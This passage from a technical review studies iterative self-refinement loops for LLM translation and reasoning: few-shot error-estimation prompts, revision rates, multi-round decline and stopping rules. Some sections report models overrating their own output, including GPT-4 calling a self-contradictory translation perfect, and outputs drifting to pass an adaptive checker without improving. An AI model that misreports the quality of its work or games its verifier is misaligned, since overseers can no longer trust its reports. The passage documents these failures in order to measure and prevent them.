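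Almaghout and colleagues found that models agreed with human annotators much less on minor errors than on major ones. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. On major errors in the WMT 2023 data, two human annotators had an F1 of 0.45 with each other, and the four models had 0.31 to 0.43 with the humans. On minor errors, the humans had 0.33 and the models only 0.12 to 0.17. A loop that revises every draft with a reported minor error will therefore make many refine calls to fix things that a human annotator wouldn't have marked.

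### GPT-3.5 with and without examples

The 2024 preprint by Feng and colleagues contains the most direct test of worked examples in a complete loop. GPT-3.5-turbo drafted translations of 200 Chinese–English segments, estimated the errors in each draft, and then refined it. The few-shot estimation prompt contained the three annotated translations described earlier, and the zero-shot prompt was the same without them.

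They also varied the prompts for the other two calls, draft and refine, giving each either no sample translations or five. The table shows the change in the average score of all 200 segments.

| Draft prompt | Estimation prompt | COMET, plain refine prompt | COMET, refine prompt with samples | BLEU, plain refine prompt | BLEU, refine prompt with samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Zero-shot | +0.04 | +0.21 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
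| Zero-shot | Few-shot | +0.51 | +0.67 | +0.11 | +0.34 |
| Few-shot | Zero-shot | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Few-shot | Few-shot | +0.21 | +0.39 | −0.29 | +0.11 |

Few-shot estimates gave a larger COMET gain than zero-shot estimates in all four comparisons, and two other trained metrics showed the same pattern. BLEU fell in every run with zero-shot estimates and in one of the four with few-shot estimates.

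Adding worked examples to the estimation prompt raised the final COMET score by nearly half a point with zero-shot drafts, but by only 0.08 or 0.16 with few-shot drafts. One reason may be that examples in the drafting prompt provide some of the same benefit. The five sample translations there raised the drafts' score from 80.01 to 80.31 before any revision. A loop that started from zero-shot drafts and used zero-shot estimates ended at 80.05 or 80.22, worse than a single call with five sample translations, despite the extra calls. With few-shot estimates it ended at 80.52 or 80.68, better than the single call.

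These differences are all small, and they come from one old model and one language pair. The four comparisons also use the same 200 source sentences, so they confirm one another less strongly than four separate tests would.

### Fewer flags on worse drafts

For zero-shot drafts and the refine prompt with samples, the average gain breaks down into the share of drafts revised and the mean change in those drafts:

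zero-shot estimates: 123/200 × 0.34 = 0.21

few-shot estimates: 99/200 × 1.35 = 0.67

With worked examples in the prompt, the model flagged about a fifth fewer drafts, and the average revised draft improved four times as much. The next table gives the same breakdown for flagged and unflagged drafts. The scores of the unflagged drafts can be calculated from the overall averages.

| Draft prompt | Estimation prompt | Drafts flagged | COMET of flagged drafts | COMET of unflagged drafts | Gain per flagged draft |
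| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Zero-shot | 123 | 79.78 | 80.38 | 0.34 |
| Zero-shot | Few-shot | 99 | 78.97 | 81.03 | 1.35 |
| Few-shot | Zero-shot | 160 | 80.07 | 81.27 | 0.28 |
| Few-shot | Few-shot | 94 | 78.67 | 81.76 | 0.83 |

The zero-shot estimates barely separated good drafts from bad ones. In the first row, the drafts the model flagged scored only 0.6 points lower than the ones it left alone. With examples the gap was 2.1 points, and for few-shot drafts it rose from 1.2 to 3.1. Flagging fewer drafts could by itself widen the gap a little if a few drafts were very bad, but probably not by this much.

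The zero-shot prompt also led the model to flag more drafts when the drafts got better, 160 instead of 123, though it should have flagged fewer. With examples, it flagged slightly fewer, 94 instead of 99.

These figures don't show how much of the larger gain came from picking worse drafts, which have more room to improve, and how much came from describing their errors more accurately. To separate the two effects, one could take the drafts that both prompts flagged and refine them using the zero-shot descriptions instead of the few-shot ones.

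Feng and colleagues checked the estimates in two other ways. In one, human experts compared the zero-shot and few-shot methods on the 200 segments and preferred few-shot in 76 cases and zero-shot in 35, with 89 ties. That split is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the many ties suggest that the examples often made little difference.

They also compared the MQM scores implied by GPT-3.5's estimates with those from the gold-standard estimates, which GPT-4 made with human help. The Kendall correlation, which measures how often two scorers put a pair of items in the same order, rose from 11.9% without examples to 20.2% with them. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-3.5 agreed with the gold standard about which of two translations was worse in 56% of pairs without examples and 60% with them. Random guessing would agree in 50% of pairs, so even the few-shot estimates were poor.

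### An overestimated error

The preprint gives one example of the difference. The source is an exclamation about a device's sound quality, and GPT-3.5's draft is "I was amazed that the sound quality was actually 3D surround!"

| Estimate | Errors reported | Effect of the refine step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Critical: mistranslation, "was actually" | None |
| Few-shot | Major: mistranslation, "actually". Minor: awkward, "I was amazed that" | "amazed" became "astonished" |
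| GPT-4 with human help | Minor: awkward, "I was amazed that" | "amazed" became "astonished" |

"Actually" is a fair translation of a Chinese word that expresses surprise. Without examples, the model called it a critical error that "inhibits comprehension of the text", which is false, and missed the only error marked in the gold standard. With examples, the model still marked "actually" as an error, but one severity level lower. Under TEaR's weights, the three estimates would give the draft MQM scores of 25, 6 and 1.

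The false alarm did no damage here because the refiner kept "actually" both times. The zero-shot estimate wasted a refine call, and the few-shot estimate led to the same sentence as the gold standard. It's debatable whether "astonished" improves on "amazed", or whether the draft needed revising at all.

### What the model may learn from the examples

Worked examples most obviously teach the model the output format. In the case above, the zero-shot answer began with an introductory sentence, left the empty fields blank and added an explanation at the end. The few-shot answer had a line for each severity, with "no-error" where there was nothing to report. The format matters because the loop's code may send a clean draft for revision if the model expresses "no error" in an unexpected way. Many model providers can now force the output into a fixed JSON structure, so examples are less necessary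 for this purpose than they were for GPT-3.5.

The model may also learn from the examples which kinds of errors exist. GPT-3.5 never reported a grammar or terminology error in its zero-shot estimates, although the prompt listed both categories. It reported both kinds when the prompt included examples of them. With either prompt, it reported none of the gold standard's errors in the format of names, a type that none of the three examples contains.

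That pattern is suggestive, but it's based on few errors, and examples can mislead in the same way. Two of the three examples contain an addition (content with no basis in the source). The gold standard has no additions for the 200 drafts, so every addition GPT-3.5 reported was either a false alarm or an error with the wrong label. But it reported some with each prompt, so the examples can't be the only cause.

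Severity is easier to define by example than in words. "Major errors disrupt the flow" is vague, while an example that labels "of high-speed rail" critical and a clumsy "etc.," minor gives the model two cases to compare other errors with. This may be why the complaint about "actually" dropped from critical to major.

Finally, examples may change how readily the model reports any error at all. TEaR's three examples contain ten marked errors, with at least one in each. Even so, the model flagged fewer drafts when it was given them. Perhaps most of the errors were so obvious that ordinary drafts looked good by comparison. Two of the examples also have "no-error" beside the critical level, which at least shows the model that it doesn't have to report an error at every level. Feng and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

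### Examples of keeping and examples of fixing

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested more directly how worked examples affect a model's readiness to change its answer, though on questions with right and wrong answers and without a separate estimate call. They gave Llama3-8B four worked examples of self-correction, in which the model either kept a correct first answer or fixed a wrong one.

When the prompt contained more examples of keeping an answer, the keep rate (CL) rose and the fix rate (CS) fell. More examples of fixing an answer had the opposite effect. With two examples of each, the model behaved much as it did with none.

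The wording of the second prompt had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared repeating the question with two other prompts. In the "confidence" prompt, they told the model that its first answer was probably right, then asked for a refined final answer. In the "critique" prompt, they wrote, "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." The table's accuracies for the confidence and critique prompts come from putting their rates into the one-round formula, with starting accuracies of 71.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BoolQ.

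| Second prompt | GSM8K: CL | GSM8K: CS | GSM8K: accuracy | BoolQ: CL | BoolQ: CS | BoolQ: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question repeated | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| "Confidence" | 93.5 | 32.9 | 75.9 | 96.1 | 8.9 | 63.2 |
| "Critique" | 77.7 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

On BoolQ, "Are you sure?" more than doubled the share of wrong answers that the model fixed, but accuracy still fell by nearly five points because the model also changed almost half of its right answers. Plain repetition did best on both benchmarks. The "confidence" prompt was safe but produced a smaller gain.

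Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts and examples mostly trade one rate for the other. If that also holds for an estimation prompt, examples that make the model stricter will raise both the detection rate, r, and the false-alarm rate, f, while lenient examples will lower both. Lenient examples can still raise accuracy when most drafts are already correct.

TEaR's examples seem to have done more than shift the balance between keeping and changing drafts, since the flagged drafts were worse and the unflagged ones better. The two findings are compatible, because an example that only demonstrates keeping or changing an answer indicates which outcome to expect, while an annotated translation also shows what an error looks like. But the difference in task and model could explain the contrast just as well, and Feng and colleagues did not measure r or f.

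### Tests with newer models

Error annotation by prompted models dates mainly from 2023. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 with three fixed examples, an approach that TEaR adopted. AutoMQM began as a few-shot prompt for Google's PaLM models. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a later version of AutoMQM, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model fine-tuned on three years of human annotations instead of being given a few in the prompt.

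TEaR kept the worked examples in its estimation prompt. The workflow diagram in Feng and colleagues' 2025 paper shows the prompt without examples, but the full prompt in the appendix has the same three as the preprint. The paper repeats the GPT-3.5 correlations and gives no zero-shot comparison for GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show whether the newer model needed the examples.

Three studies since then have compared error annotation with and without examples, and their results don't agree. Almaghout and colleagues tried examples with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They report, without giving figures, that examples didn't improve agreement with human annotators, so they used zero-shot prompts throughout. Their prompts did include an adapted version of the full guidelines for human annotators, much more than the few lines in TEaR's zero-shot prompt.

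Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, report results for two models asked to mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions, that a model had written from data. They scored each prompt on 84 texts they had annotated themselves.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B: F1 | Llama 3.3 70B: errors per text | DeepSeek-R1 70B: F1 | DeepSeek-R1 70B: errors per text |
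| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines, no examples | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Guidelines and five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| No detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Guidelines and a request to reason first | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Worked examples improved Llama's performance but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had already warned that few-shot prompts make it worse. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered both models' performance and made them report more errors. When time to work on the prompt is limited, the guidelines look like a safer place to start than the examples.

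The last row shows a surprising result: Llama reported only a third as many errors when Kasner and colleagues told it to reason first. Asking for a short reason with each error made little difference to either model. With only 84 texts, a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 in F1 could be partly noise, but the drops from 0.20 to 0.11 and 0.09 are harder to attribute to noise.

The third study is closest to TEaR's task. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, had GPT-4o annotate Chinese–English translations. Human annotators marked an average of about 1.6 errors per segment, of which 0.3 were major.

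| Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot, slight errors dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Major errors | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F1, error spans | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| F1, severity | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| F1, error type | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o had been far too severe. The new prompt brought its major errors close to the human level but hardly changed which words it marked or how well its scores tracked the human ones.

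However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two examples, because Wang and colleagues also added an explanation of each error type and replaced the labels "major" and "minor" with a scale from 1 to 5, counting only 4 and 5 as major. The new scale could account for most of the fall in major errors. It also let them discard every error rated 1 or 2, which left slightly fewer errors than the humans had marked, as the last column shows.

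One of the two examples showed an omission, an error type that GPT-4o missed in the zero-shot test but identified once it had the examples. But the zero-shot prompt hadn't listed omission as an error type, and it had asked for the faulty words in the translation, which can't be quoted when the error is missing text. Adding a line of instruction about omissions might have worked equally well.

Instructions sometimes fail. For one dataset, Almaghout and colleagues prompted the models to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. About 60% of the translations meant for Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators gave these zero, but the models gave them high scores because the meaning was right. A worked example seems worth trying for this sort of error, though there is no evidence yet that it would help.

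The choice of model can matter much more than anything in the prompt. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) gave four models the same few-shot prompt and compared their error spans with those of professional translators on 225 segments in nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55, Mistral-Large 0.23, GPT-4o mini 0.15 and Llama 4 0.13. GPT-4o mini, the model behind TEaR's 2025 results, found only 9% of the spans that the translators had marked. The matching rule was strict, requiring an overlap of at least 80% of the shorter span, but it was the same for all four models.

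None of the newer comparisons includes a refine step. They measure how closely the estimates match human annotation, and a small improvement in that match might improve the final text a lot or not at all. It's plausible that examples matter less for recent models, which follow written guidelines better and no longer need to see the output format. The evidence for this is one sentence without figures from Almaghout and colleagues, and the drop for DeepSeek-R1 when examples were added. The evidence against it is that examples helped Llama and, less clearly, GPT-4o.

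### Choosing examples

A reasonable starting point is a zero-shot prompt with detailed guidelines, a fixed output format and an explicit way to report no errors. Xu and colleagues tell the model to return an empty list in that case. The request should be neutral, such as "list any errors, or return an empty list" rather than "identify the errors in this translation", which implies that there are some.

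Adding worked examples is then worth testing, with the same drafts and refine prompt. The number of examples is largely a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues used two, TEaR uses three and Kasner and colleagues used five, and none of these studies varied the number. Three to five is a sensible first attempt, but no result here shows that it works better than one or ten.

The balance between faulty and error-free examples is probably more important. TEaR's prompt has no error-free example, which is odd because it is meant to leave good drafts alone. Adding one or two seems an obvious improvement, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that they would make the model less likely to flag errors. None of these studies tested this for error annotation, and too many error-free examples could make the model miss real errors.

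The best mix of clean and faulty examples presumably depends on how many of the drafts are good. If 90% are good, false alarms are the main danger, and more of the examples should be clean. If most are bad, mostly faulty examples may work better. An even mix is the natural default, although it did no better than no examples in Yang and colleagues' test. It could still help in an annotation prompt by showing the format and the severity levels.

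The most useful error-free examples may be drafts that look slightly unusual but are correct. A model can learn more about what counts as an error from a free paraphrase marked "no error" than from a perfect word-for-word translation. The faulty examples could include both a small error and a glaring one, plus any type of error that the model has been missing. This advice is also untested.

Examples from the operator's own material may work better than borrowed ones, but the model can copy from them. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024) describes a version of AutoMQM given human-annotated examples for the test set it will mark. In the cases shown, the model sometimes copied an error span from the examples correctly, sometimes rightly declined to copy one, and sometimes found an error that the examples didn't contain. Operators who use their own examples should keep those drafts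 out of the set used to measure r and f, or the estimates will look better than they are.

It also helps to proofread the examples. TEaR's third example marks "partake" as an error in a Czech translation, but the translation has "partaje". The prompt shows the model a quotation that doesn't match the text, and a refiner that receives such a quotation has to infer which word it refers to.

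## Deciding what to revise and when to stop

An operator uses the error estimate to decide whether to revise a draft and whether to run another round on the result. Revising too readily makes good drafts worse, and running too many rounds can undo the first round's improvements.

### Which drafts to revise

Revising a flagged draft is a bet that it really is wrong. If p is the probability that it is, the earlier break-even condition becomes

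p > d / (g + d)

where g is again the chance of repairing a flagged wrong draft and d the chance of spoiling a flagged right one. In the earlier example, 100 of the 180 flagged drafts were wrong, so p was 56%, just above the break-even value of 50%. If 950 of the 1,000 drafts start out right, p is only 21%, and the operator would do better to ignore the flags. A more careful refiner changes the answer, though. With d at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the break-even value falls to 17%, and even those flags are worth acting on.

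The drafts that TEaR selected for revision using its error estimates were clearly worse than the rest. For each method, the table divides the 2,037 English–Chinese drafts into those it changed and those it left alone, and compares their quality before revision. The figures for the unchanged drafts were calculated from the overall averages that Feng and colleagues report.

| Method | Drafts revised | COMETKiwi, revised | COMETKiwi, left alone | XCOMET, revised | XCOMET, left alone |
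| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bad Target" prompt | 1,854 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| Propose-then-rewrite prompt | 1,694 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| XCOMET's error spans | 1,417 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| TEaR | 693 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 92.4 |

The drafts that the "Bad Target" prompt changed were hardly any worse than the few it returned unchanged. XCOMET's spans separated good drafts from bad ones better, but the rule was to revise any draft with a marked span, and 70% of drafts had one.

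Revision can make a draft worse even when the model chooses well which drafts to revise. In a test on 50 Chinese–English segments, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4 flagged 7 of its own drafts, Mistral-7B flagged 20 and GPT-3.5 flagged 24. Human judges preferred the revision for 19 of these 51 drafts and the original for 9, with 23 ties. In some of the ties, the model had returned the flagged draft unchanged. GPT-3.5 did this with 37 of the 130 drafts it flagged in a larger Hebrew–English test. Returning a draft unchanged wastes a call but does no harm, so the refine step can leave alone some drafts that were flagged by mistake.

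In the word game Codenames, the model has to give a one-word clue that leads a guesser to certain words on the board and away from others. Each correct guess earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsider its clues, it changed about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models' scores rose.

A high revision rate isn't harmful in itself, since replacing every clue with an equally good one would leave the score the same. Haiku's new clues were worse on average, perhaps because it had already given its best one. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs changing. This is useful because an operator can measure the revision rate without knowing the right answers.

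A numerical cut-off gives the operator more control over how many drafts to revise. *SAINF* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one when translating text with rare, ambiguous or culturally specific terms. The model translates with the help of dictionary entries, then scores its own translation. If the score is below the cut-off, the model identifies the problem terms, writes an interpretation of each, checks those interpretations and uses them to revise the translation. The paper reports better translations than those from established methods on the ChallengeWMT benchmark.

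Limiting the revision to particular terms probably also lowers d, because the model is less likely to change the rest of the sentence. Raising the threshold catches more bad drafts but also sends more good ones for revision. The right threshold depends on how the model uses the scale, so the operator has to test several on drafts of known quality.

### Five rounds with GPT-3.5, eight with GPT-4o mini

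Feng and colleagues ran two experiments with several rounds of TEaR, and the results led to different conclusions. In the 2024 preprint, they tracked the Chinese–English drafts that GPT-3.5 had flagged. BLEURT, shown in the table, is another learned metric that compares the output with a reference.

| Version | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 78.67 | 77.22 | 64.28 |
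| Round 1 | 79.50 | 78.91 | 65.91 |
| Round 2 | 79.29 | 78.42 | 65.65 |
| Round 3 | 79.28 | 78.47 | 65.17 |
| Round 4 | 79.12 | 78.39 | 65.30 |
| Round 5 | 79.20 | 78.35 | 65.01 |

All three metrics peaked after one round and then fell slightly. After five rounds, the translations were still better than the drafts, but more than half of the BLEURT gain was gone.

The 2025 paper used GPT-4o mini and scored all 2,037 English–Chinese translations, including those the loop never revised.

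| Version | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MQM score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 82.07 | 87.75 | 3.70 |
| Round 1 | 82.33 | 87.99 | 3.18 |
| Round 8 | 82.44 | 88.31 | 2.40 |

The extra rounds seem to help here, and most of the improvement in MQM score came in rounds after the first. But as noted earlier, the feedback came from a prompt similar to the one used for scoring, so the score becomes more doubtful with every round. Eight rounds of removing whatever such a prompt detects will lower the score even if all the errors that neither model notices remain.

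Some of the later improvement is probably real, since scores also rose on XCOMET, which was not used in the loop. But 70% of the total gain measured by COMETKiwi came in the first round, which took 2,730 estimate and refine calls. The other seven rounds could have taken up to 9,702 more.

Both experiments also report COMETKiwi scores, which allows a rough comparison between them. After round one, GPT-3.5's translations lost 0.56 points. GPT-4o mini's gained 0.11 points over the whole test set, or about 0.3 for each draft it had originally flagged. The gap between the two loops is therefore much smaller than it appears from the MQM scores, though the COMETKiwi scores still moved in opposite directions.

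The most likely reason is that the error estimates were inaccurate. Feng and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 reported errors that did not exist and then made poor corrections. The language direction and the prompts also differed, so the model may not be the only cause.

They also ran five rounds with GPT-4 on the 50 segments mentioned above. Its BLEURT score rose from 70.08 to 70.20 in the first round and then alternated between 70.23 and 70.20. Improvement seems to have stopped after the first round, although Feng and colleagues call it consistent. A difference of 0.03 over 50 segments could come from a single sentence switching between two wordings.

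### What goes wrong in later rounds

Besides the problem of invented errors, meaning can drift during revision. Chen, Guo and colleagues found this in *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (2024), when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite its translations up to four times without any error estimate. They compared the paper's "Bad Target" prompt with a plain request for a better translation and with a request to paraphrase the translation without seeing the source.

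| German–English | BLEU | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 30.90 | 86.06 |
| Plain request | 23.14 | 85.25 |
| Prompt that calls the draft bad | 22.88 | 84.52 |
| Paraphrase without the source | 11.01 | 80.44 |

In almost all the paraphrasing runs, the scores fell with every round. Each round built on the small changes in meaning from the last, and the model had no source to check against. Keeping the source in the prompt prevented most of the decline. For Chinese–English, calling the draft bad in the prompt even raised the COMET score from 81.99 to 85.38.

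Repetition seems to help, since the two rewriting prompts usually did best after more than one round. But Chen and colleagues chose the best round with COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference, so the stopping point depended on an outside estimate. Their human evaluation also mostly covered the first round. Native speakers found first-round revisions more natural than the drafts in all four language directions. On overall quality, bilingual judges preferred the revision in 26 cases and the draft in 18, with 56 ties.

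A model's scores for its own text can also keep rising when the text isn't improving. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds of refinement with six models on translation, constrained generation and maths. Each model scored its own versions, and the loop kept a revision only if it scored higher than the previous version. For translation, they used the MQM scale with the sign reversed, from −25 to 0 (perfect).

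One of GPT-4's translations from Yoruba is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do.

| Version | Translation | Human score | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| Round 1 | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Round 2 | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

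The mice in the original are four months old, but the model turned their age into a number of rats. Every version contradicts itself, yet GPT-4 called the last one perfect. Its revisions had changed little except the opening word and the description of the rats.

To check the pattern, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba–English translations from each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds. The human scores did not measurably improve. The table gives the average number of points by which each model overrated its own work.

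| Model | Draft | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Some of the growth would happen without any such preference, because the loop keeps whichever version gets the highest score. Suppose all eleven versions of a translation deserve −10, and the model's scores are off by up to 5 points at random in either direction. The highest of the eleven scores will average about −6, so the model will seem to overrate its work by about 4 points even though its scoring is unbiased. To isolate a model's preference for its own text, one would also have to measure how generously it scores other models' translations. In either case, the operator can't treat a rising self-score as evidence of progress.

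### Free answers, fixed options and false verdicts

How an answer changes over several rounds also depends on whether the question is free-response or multiple-choice. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in both formats, then had them review their previous answers for up to five rounds. One set of questions was about ambiguous pronouns and the other about common misconceptions.

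On free-response questions, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell. Early changes were often corrections, while later ones more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept most of their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

Fixed options don't guarantee that stability. GPT-3.5 abandoned many right answers on CommonsenseQA when the prompt told it to find problems. Rahmani and colleagues instead used a neutral request to review earlier answers and kept all of them in the prompt, which may have encouraged repetition. Some of the changes in the free responses may also come from the grading, since other models marked those answers and could have marked a right answer wrong after a harmless rewording.

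Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, tested what happens when the verdict carries no information. For up to 20 rounds, they told the model that every answer was correct, or that every answer was incorrect. These are its best scores in any round, in percent, on AIME 2025 and GPQA:

| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
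| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

GPT-5 mini lost little, while o4-mini lost up to 18 points. On AIME, o4-mini did better when told it was always wrong, presumably because it kept trying, but on GPQA it did better when told it was always right.

Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are robust to misleading feedback, but they score each model by its best of 20 rounds, which ignores any later drop in accuracy. A model that reached 90% in round two and then changed right answers to wrong ones would get the same score as one that stayed at 90%. An operator who doesn't know the right answers also can't tell which round was best.

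Taking a majority vote over the model's attempts avoids relying on any single round. When o4-mini was told "incorrect" after every attempt, voting raised the best score from 72.7% to 77.8% on GPQA and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME. Voting only works for short answers that can match exactly, so it can't be used for translations or essays.

### Stopping rules

Most loops use one of four rules, or a combination:

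| Rule | Extra cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when the estimate finds no error | One estimate call per round | False alarms keep the loop going, and a missed error ends it too soon |
| Stop when the text no longer changes | At least one round that achieves nothing | The text may be stable and wrong |
| Stop after a fixed number of rounds | None for the decision itself | Easy inputs get too many rounds and hard ones may get too few |
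| Keep the better of two versions | A score or comparison in every round | The judge may prefer the worse version |

TEaR stops revising a draft when the estimate finds no error. This rule protects good drafts, provided that the loop never checks an accepted draft again. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of flagging a clean draft. Over five rounds, 41% of clean drafts will get at least one false alarm if the loop rechecks everything, but only 10% will if it stops checking each draft after the first "no error".

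*Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), a method for answering questions about tables in document images, adds a confidence requirement. The loop stops when the model reports, with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5, that no further changes are needed, or after three rounds. This requirement works against its stated purpose of preventing over-correction, because an answer that the model rates as probably fine is revised again. Requiring high confidence before revising would better protect correct answers.

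Edits tend to get smaller as a model keeps revising a text. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studied GPT-5.5 as it repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine learning papers. Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds, after which only small changes continued. Because the edits may never stop completely, a loop can stop when the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between two versions) falls below a set value.

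Edit distance treats a harmless rewording as a change. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) instead measures the difference in meaning and stops when it stays small for several rounds in a row. The difference may never stay small, so the loop still needs a maximum number of rounds. Neither measure assesses quality, and either would end the loop on the programs that models returned ten times with the same bug.

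Fixing the number of rounds in advance makes the amount of computation predictable, but there is no obvious number to choose. When Tu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own feedback, its accuracy peaked in round 6 on AIME, round 9 on another set of maths problems and round 17 on a coding benchmark. These peaks are partly noise, since the highest of 20 similar scores can fall in any round.

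*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that gains shrank from round to round in all three models tested, while compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Under those conditions, the best policy is to use the same stopping threshold in every round, which consistently beat running a fixed number of rounds. This result is less useful for loops like GPT-3.5's, where later rounds lowered quality.

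Keeping the better of the draft and the revision would be the safest rule with a reliable judge, because a bad revision could never replace a good draft. Xu and colleagues' loop used this rule, but the human scores didn't improve because the model that wrote the text also judged it. A different model or a learned metric is a better judge. The rule should also favour the draft when the scores are close, since small differences are mostly noise.

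*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It estimates how often the checker accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones, and how often a revision repairs or damages an output. The loop stops when another revision is no longer expected to improve the output. If the checker is too unreliable to support that decision, the loop keeps the best version so far. Reliability is measured by Youden's J, which is r − f. When r and f are equal, the checker flags right and wrong drafts equally often, so its flags carry no information. The fallback is also weakest then if the same checker has to pick the best version.

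For a translation or writing loop, a sensible default is to revise once, or not at all if the estimate lists no errors. A second round is justified only if a judge outside the loop prefers its results to the first round's on a sample.

### Stopping when the generator adapts to the checker

A check can become less reliable as the loop runs. If the model receives the check's verdicts, its later outputs may pass without being any better. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) develops a stopping rule for this situation.

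The operator first needs a log of past runs with every round's output labelled right or wrong. Suppose a new run has reached round three and the checker gives the output 9 out of 10. The rule compares that score with the round-three scores of wrong outputs in the past runs. If wrong outputs often got a 9 by that round, the score is weak evidence that the new output is right, even if it would have been strong evidence in round one.

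To compare the new score with the scores of past wrong outputs, the method pools them and gives each score a weight. The weights sum to 1, and scores that look more typical of right outputs get larger ones. The method then multiplies the new score's weight by the number of scores in the pool. With 99 past wrong outputs and a weight of 0.3 on the new score, the result is 100 × 0.3 = 30. If the new output is also wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the others in the pool, so the result will average no more than 1. A large result is therefore evidence that the output is right, and the loop stops when the result is large enough.

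The required payoff is high because every round gives a wrong output another chance to pass. With 50 rounds and an error limit of 10%, a single output would need a payoff of 500, which is impossible with a pool of 100. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to work out how far they can lower the required payoff without exceeding the error limit.

For a loop that returns one output, the method guarantees that the probability of accepting a wrong output is no higher than the limit. But runs that accept nothing count as error-free, so if only half the runs accept an output, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of the accepted outputs to be wrong.

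In a simulation, the checker gradually shifted its reward from the right target to a wrong one nearby. With a limit of 10%, the rule accepted a wrong output in 8.2% of runs. Hegazy and colleagues also tested the rule on protein design. The checker used a fast structure predictor, and the slower AlphaFold 3 provided the labels. At higher limits, the loop returned more designs and made more errors.

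They didn't test the rule on text, where labels would usually have to come from people. A three-round translation loop with 300 past runs would need 900 labels, or about $900 at the MQM price given earlier. The new runs also have to resemble the old ones, so a change of model, prompt or type of text could require a new log. If the loop never accepts anything, the operator still has to decide whether to deliver the draft or send it to a person.

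## Getting better error estimates

A model that overlooks an error in its own output may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. The first problem requires a better model or outside information, but rearranging the same model calls might solve the second. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two causes by showing models the same error in two places.

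### The blind spot

One test item pairs the question "What is 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer, 3. In the external version, both are in the user's message. In the internal version, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In one example, the model explains at some length that the answer is 2 when the mistake is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the mistake is in its own reply.

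A model that corrects the external error must have the knowledge to do so. The blind spot measures how much of that ability disappears in the internal version:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error) / (accuracy after an external error)

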